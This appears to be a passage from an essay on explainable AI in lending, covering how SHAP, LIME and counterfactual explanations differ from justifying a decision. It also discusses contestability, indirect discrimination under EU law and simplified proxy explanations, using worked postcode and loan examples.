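The model relies on the postcode because lenders lost more money on past loans there. Perhaps the houses often flood, which makes them poor security. Perhaps a factory closed during the years covered by the training data and many borrowers lost their jobs, but the factory has since reopened. Or perhaps lenders used to charge people there higher interest because of their ethnicity, and the higher payments pushed many of them into default.

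If flooding caused the losses, the refusal might be justified. If the factory closure caused them, the refusal is a mistake, because the pattern has ended. If discriminatory interest rates caused them, the prediction may be correct, but the lender may still be wrong to act on it. The model, its SHAP values and its counterfactuals could be the same in all three cases, so even a perfect explanation of the model wouldn't show which case applies.

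A decision can also be well supported when nobody can explain it. The philosopher Alex John London argues this about medicine in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieved pain, because they had good evidence that it did. London concludes that carefully testing a medical system's accuracy can matter more than explaining how it works.

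A lender could collect similar evidence by lending to a random sample of people its model would refuse. Suppose 150 of 500 such borrowers default, compared with 25 of 500 borrowers the model approves. The lender then has good evidence that the model identifies riskier borrowers, even if nobody understands how.

*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) calls this epistemic justification. It rests on a model's track record, so the model can be opaque as long as the test is large enough and future cases resemble the tested ones. The paper distinguishes it from moral justification, which concerns things like fairness and legitimacy. A model that predicts badly will almost always lack both, but one that predicts well can still lack moral justification. For example, the lender's trial would have the same result even if discriminatory interest rates had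 caused the defaults.

The comparison with medicine also has limits. A drug trial measures the benefit to the people who take the drug, and a patient can decline it, whereas the lender's trial measures the benefit to the lender, and the applicant has no say. Of the 500 people the model would have refused, 350 repaid their loans. The trial may justify the lender's policy, but it would give those 350 people little reason to accept a refusal.

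Muralidharan and Savulescu propose a more demanding standard, algorithmic justifiability, which requires an algorithm to enable people to understand why its decision is correct. They argue that this would serve fairness, trust and contestability better than openness about the algorithm's inner workings. A track record alone would not meet this standard, because it shows that decisions tend to be correct but not why.

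### When a reason seems to make sense

People usually judge whether an explanation justifies a decision by asking whether the reason makes sense to them. Selbst and Barocas (2018), in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, argue that this reliance on intuition often goes unnoticed. They distinguish inscrutable models, whose rules people cannot follow, from nonintuitive ones, whose rules people can follow but cannot see why they should hold. Explanation methods address only inscrutability.

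Intuition works well when a rule is obviously wrong. Caruana and colleagues found that a model had learned to associate asthma with a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. The pattern in the data was real because patients with asthma monitored their breathing, went to hospital earlier and got faster treatment, but anyone with a little medical knowledge could see that asthma itself doesn't protect people. Selbst and Barocas ask what would have happened if the model had relied on skin cancer instead. Even an expert couldn't have explained that pattern, and it would have been wrong to dismiss it just because it was strange.

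People can also be too quick to find a story. In a well-known demonstration, LIME showed that an image classifier was using snow in the background to tell wolves from huskies. While writing about it, Selbst and Barocas disagreed about which animal had appeared in the snow and had to look it up. They suspect the story would have been just as convincing with the animals swapped.

Machine learning often finds strange patterns that may be valid, and finding them is much of its purpose. One study found that employees who had installed their own web browser stayed longer in their jobs. Some technical researchers would accept such a pattern unless it was obviously flawed. Some legal scholars would forbid an employer to use it if it disadvantaged a protected group and nobody could explain it. Neither rule helps establish whether the pattern is a good basis for hiring.

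Selbst and Barocas argue that developers should instead document how they built the model, including their goals, their constraints and the alternatives they rejected. In their example, a lender uses social media data that have no intuitive connection with repayment. Its records might show that adding the data reduced the racial disparity in the model's decisions, a fact that no explanation of the finished model would reveal. In the postcode case, the records could show whether the developers had tried flood maps instead and how much less accurate the model would have been with them.

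The records should also cover how the lender uses the scores. A predatory lender could use an ordinary prediction of default to find people in underserved areas who would accept an excessive interest rate. Each score would have the same explanation as at a responsible lender, and people can see that the practice is wrong without understanding the model.

A lender writes its own records, so it could make a careless choice look thoughtful. But dated test results are harder to invent than a rationale, and a court can question the developers about them. Selbst and Barocas accept that some models will remain hard to judge even with full documentation.

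### What a short list of reasons leaves out

A refusal letter gives a few reasons out of many, and choosing them involves value judgements. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) identifies four assumptions behind counterfactual explanations and the main reasons that US lenders must give.

An explanation that tells a rejected loan applicant which inputs to change assumes that each change corresponds to something she can do. An applicant who needs a higher income may change jobs, which resets her length of employment. If the model also uses that input, the lender may refuse her again. The explanation also assumes that the training data can show which changes are comparable in size. One lender's data might equate an extra year in a job with $5,000 of income and another's with $10,000, so the two lenders could give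 her different reasons. Neither figure reflects how hard the changes would be for her.

Counterfactuals and principal reasons also assume that the inputs matter only to this decision. Someone who needs a new job for its health insurance shouldn't stay in her current one just to improve her credit application. Finally, they assume that the model stays the same, that increasing an input always moves the result in the same direction, and that the result is only a yes or a no. But a model might favour people with two to four years in their job over people with five or more, and an applicant who follows the lender's advice might be offered a loan at an interest rate she would never accept.

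The preference for easy changes affects justification as well as advice. Barocas and colleagues warn that a method that looks for the easiest change might hide the fact that a decision depended largely on race, and lead people to believe that the outcome was under their control. In the postcode example, suppose that an extra £2,000 of income would also have got the applicant the loan. A method that favours easy changes would probably report the income, and she would not learn that her postcode had counted against her.

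Barocas and colleagues consider principal reasons closer to a justification, because they tell the applicant what counted most against her, even if she can't change it. But a principal reason still describes what the lender did. "Postcode" would be the correct principal reason whether the losses came from floods, the factory or discriminatory interest rates.

### What it takes to contest a decision

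Huang and Grote define contestability as giving a person information she can use to demand that a decision be revoked. The information must show a serious possibility of error, enough to trigger a review but not necessarily enough to overturn the decision. They contrast this with recourse, which helps her get a better decision next time and depends on things she can change, such as her savings. Contesting a decision often depends on things that should not have counted, such as race or age, which she usually can't change. A single counterfactual is therefore unlikely to serve both purposes.

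Huang and Grote give an example in which an employer would have hired Kenji if he had had one more year of experience, or if he had been white. They argue that he should be able to rely on the second counterfactual even if the first is the smaller change. Ruling out discrimination can also require testing combinations of traits. A model might reject a woman who is not white, and still reject her if only her race or only her sex were different, but accept her if she were a white man. With three yes-or-no traits there are 7 possible changes to test, and with ten there are 1,023.

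Even the right counterfactual may be only part of the case against a decision. Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder, applied for low-skill service jobs, and employers rejected him after personality tests. To contest the rejections, he would have had to show both that a better test score would have got him an interview and that his illness had lowered his score and was irrelevant to the work. Behm had reports from previous jobs to support this, but another applicant with the same counterfactual might not.

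Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) prove in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* that a suspicious explanation shows little about the decision itself. People often spot errors by comparing an explanation with a rule of thumb, for example that very similar people should get the same decision. Even if the rule is correct, a counterfactual that conflicts with it proves only that the model makes a wrong decision somewhere near the person's case. A conflicting LIME explanation may prove even less, namely that some of the model's estimates nearby are wrong.

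In a lending version of one of their counterexamples, a lender approves anyone whose estimated chance of repaying is above 50%. One applicant's true chance is 20%, and the model estimates it at 40%, so the lender refuses her. An almost identical applicant has a true chance of 26%, but the model estimates it at 52%, so the lender approves him. She is right that they should get the same decision, but the mistake was to approve him, and correcting it would not get her the loan.

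Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that bear more directly on the applicant's own case. The simplest is evidence that the lender used incorrect data about her and that correcting the data changes the decision. To find such errors, she needs to see her data and test corrected values. A counterfactual reveals an error only if it happens to include the wrong entry, so Huang and Grote recommend that lenders ask applicants to confirm their records.

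The applicant can also show that equally good models disagree about her. Suppose the lender trains 100 models identically except for arbitrary settings such as the random seed, and 30 of them approve her. A model picked at random then has at least a 30% chance of being wrong about her, because 30 models are wrong if refusal is correct and 70 are wrong if approval is correct. This does not mean that her actual refusal has a 30% chance of being wrong, since all 70 models that refused her may be right. But the disagreement does show that the outcome depended partly on an arbitrary choice, which is a good reason for a person to review it.

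Finally, she can present relevant evidence that the model never considered, and an explanation can help her choose it. If the lender tells her that her postcode counted against her because of flooding, she can send a survey showing that her house is on a hill. Huang and Grote describe a similar case in which a model predicts that a vegan man is at high risk of chronic fatigue, presumably because vegan diets often contain less iron. The man has thalassemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave patients with too much iron, so the usual pattern probably doesn't apply to him. However, he would need considerable medical knowledge to make that argument.

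Freiesleben and colleagues argue that considering more evidence never increases the expected number of wrong decisions, even with ideal predictions. This is true for a cut-off of 50%, but not for every cut-off. Suppose a lender requires an 85% chance of repayment and every applicant has a 90% chance, so it approves all 100 and 10 default. New evidence then shows that half of them are certain to repay and the other half have an 80% chance. The lender now refuses 50 people, 40 of whom would have repaid, so wrong decisions rise from 10 to 40. The lender may still be better off, since a high cut-off makes sense if a default costs far more than a missed customer. The extra evidence helps the lender apply its standard, but it doesn't necessarily help the applicants.

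All three kinds of evidence test the decision against the lender's own goals and cut-off. They could show that the lender misjudged the applicant, but not that it was wrong to consider postcodes at all. Showing that requires a norm that the two sides can argue about. *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, by Kolarova and Schmude (2025), similarly argues that contesting a decision requires transparency about its rationale as well as about the system.

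Henin and Le Métayer built norms into a formal framework in 2021, with an interactive tool called Algocate. As Freiesleben and colleagues describe it, the tool generates evidence for and against a decision, and people contest the decision by appealing to norms. Freiesleben and colleagues consider the idea sound but hard to put into practice, because it requires a complete logical statement of the norms and a ranking of arguments by strength. A lender could start with one rule, that location may count only when it affects the value of the security. The applicant could then dispute the flood risk, and the lender could not defend the refusal by pointing to defaults caused by the factory closure.

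Leonelli (2026) argues in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* that post-hoc explanations are not a sound basis for contesting decisions, because someone who challenges a LIME or SHAP explanation is only challenging an approximation of the model. This is a fair criticism of a LIME formula that nobody has checked, but it doesn't apply to the postcode counterfactual, because resubmitting the file showed how the model itself behaves.

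As a remedy, Huang and Grote propose letting people test a limited number of counterfactuals of their choice, with help from a case worker who knows the law and the model. This would make it harder for a lender to reveal only harmless counterfactuals. The limit is necessary because unlimited queries could expose private data or allow someone to copy the model, but an applicant may run out of queries before finding the one she needs. Case workers would also cost money, and Huang and Grote leave open how much expense is reasonable.

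### Zero attribution and unequal outcomes

Discrimination law shows why an explanation cannot replace a justification. In the EU, direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably because of a protected trait such as ethnicity. Indirect discrimination means using a neutral-looking criterion that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage, unless the criterion is an appropriate and necessary means to a legitimate aim. A claimant must first establish a prima facie case, meaning facts from which a court may presume discrimination, and the other side must then rebut it.

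Vale, El-Sharif and Ali (2022), in *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) post-hoc explainability methods*, examine whether the findings of post-hoc methods can meet these definitions at the prima facie stage. They argue that the methods cannot guarantee the insights they generate, and that nobody should rely on these methods alone to ensure fair outcomes.

The postcode example shows why an explanation cannot rule out discrimination. Suppose a lender approves everyone north of the river and refuses everyone south of it, and two ethnic groups of 1,000 applicants each live mostly on opposite sides.

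| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| North of the river, approved | 800 | 200 |
| South of the river, refused | 200 | 800 |
| Approval rate | 80% | 20% |

The model never receives the applicants' ethnicity, so changing it cannot affect any decision. If SHAP replaces missing features with values drawn from the whole population, ethnicity gets an attribution of exactly zero for everyone. Postcode accounts for the whole difference between a refused applicant's result and the average approval rate of 50%, in both groups. These explanations are correct, but members of group A are still four times as likely to get a loan as members of group B. The explanations would be the same if the lender had chosen the river as a boundary to exclude group B.

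The version of SHAP that credits correlated inputs gives ethnicity a score, although the model never uses ethnicity. For a refused member of group B, it attributes −15 percentage points to ethnicity and −35 to the postcode. For a refused member of group A, the figures are +15 and −65.

The approval rates are much better evidence of indirect discrimination than either set of SHAP values. An explanation can still help the claimant by identifying the postcode as the criterion the lender has to justify. The lender would then need to show, for example, that flood risk threatens its security and that it could not manage that risk with less harm to group B by using a flood map of individual houses.

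A non-zero attribution doesn't settle whether a decision is justified either, because a model can use a protected trait to make results more equal. In the heart-attack study by Bin Tareaf and colleagues, the repair that nearly closed the gap in detection between women and men included a separate adjustment for each sex. An attribution method would correctly show that the repaired model used sex. Whether the law allows such an adjustment depends on the setting.

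Equal outcomes can also hide unequal treatment. In *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, Popoola and Sheppard (2026) imagine two loan applicants who are identical except for their protected group. A lender approves both, but its model penalises one more heavily for debt and rewards the other more generously for income. Comparing approvals would miss this, but an explanation might reveal it. Popoola and Sheppard nevertheless maintain that post-hoc methods can never certify that a model's reasoning is fair. The two claims are consistent because one reliable example is enough to show unequal treatment, but no number of harmless examples can rule it out.

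A counterfactual that changes only the protected trait can be strong evidence of direct discrimination. Huang and Grote argue that a person who would have got an interview if she had been white has grounds to demand a review, even if the model accepts the same share of each group. The conclusion of Vale and colleagues is therefore right as a warning against relying on explanations alone, but a checked explanation may still help to establish a prima facie case.

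Changing only the race field in an applicant's file shows whether the model responds to that field, but not what would have happened to the applicant if she had lived as a member of another race. Race can affect where people live, which schools they attend and how much they earn, so the altered file may not describe any realistic person. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) draws on philosophy and social science to argue that categories such as race often do not allow a meaningful counterfactual change.

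### Finding defects that accuracy tests miss

Someone who accepts the difference between explanation and justification can still argue that a justification is unsafe until people have looked for reasons against it. The pneumonia model supports this view. Someone had to know its asthma rule to see that the model was dangerous, because an ordinary accuracy test would not have exposed the problem. The test patients with asthma had received the same prompt care as those in the training data. If a hospital had used the model to send asthma patients home, it would have removed the care that was keeping them alive.

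Explanations can therefore undermine a justification that seemed sound from outcomes alone, and a lender that never looks for such problems has a weaker case for its model. But the pneumonia example supports readable models at least as much as post-hoc methods, since Caruana and colleagues concluded that a model should be simple enough for experts to inspect. A post-hoc explanation can serve the same purpose only if it is accurate enough to show the harmful rule.

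People also have to recognise a defect as a defect, which is easier with asthma than with a web browser or a postcode. Huang and Grote cite researchers who think explanations are best suited to sanity checks and that other remedies work better, such as preparing the data more carefully and detecting cases unlike those in the training data. A check that finds nothing wrong adds some support for a model, but the lender still has to show that the model predicts well and that its criteria are acceptable.

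### Simplified explanations as idealisations

The philosopher Will Fleisher defends simplified explanations in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* (2022). Critics such as Rudin object that an explanation which differs from the model must be wrong somewhere. Fleisher replies that scientists often gain understanding from models they know to be false in some respects. The ideal gas law inaccurately treats molecules as points that do not attract each other, but it still helps people understand why heating a sealed container raises the pressure. A proxy model could similarly help people understand a black box by leaving out details that make little difference.

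An explanation can be useful without being perfectly faithful. An analyst who wanted a general picture of the two-input loan model could learn from its linear proxy, 10 + 50A + 30B, that a stable income and a clean record both help, and that income matters more on average.

But physicists know which assumptions of the gas law are false and roughly when that matters, such as at very high pressure. The recipient of a proxy explanation usually knows neither. The linear proxy leaves out the interaction between income and payment record, so it approves the applicant whom the real model refuses.

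Fleisher's defence therefore works best for people who want to understand a model's general behaviour and who know where the simplification fails. A lender could meet that condition by stating what the proxy ignores and checking that it gives the right decision in the applicant's case. Without those steps, the applicant cannot tell a useful idealisation from a mistake.
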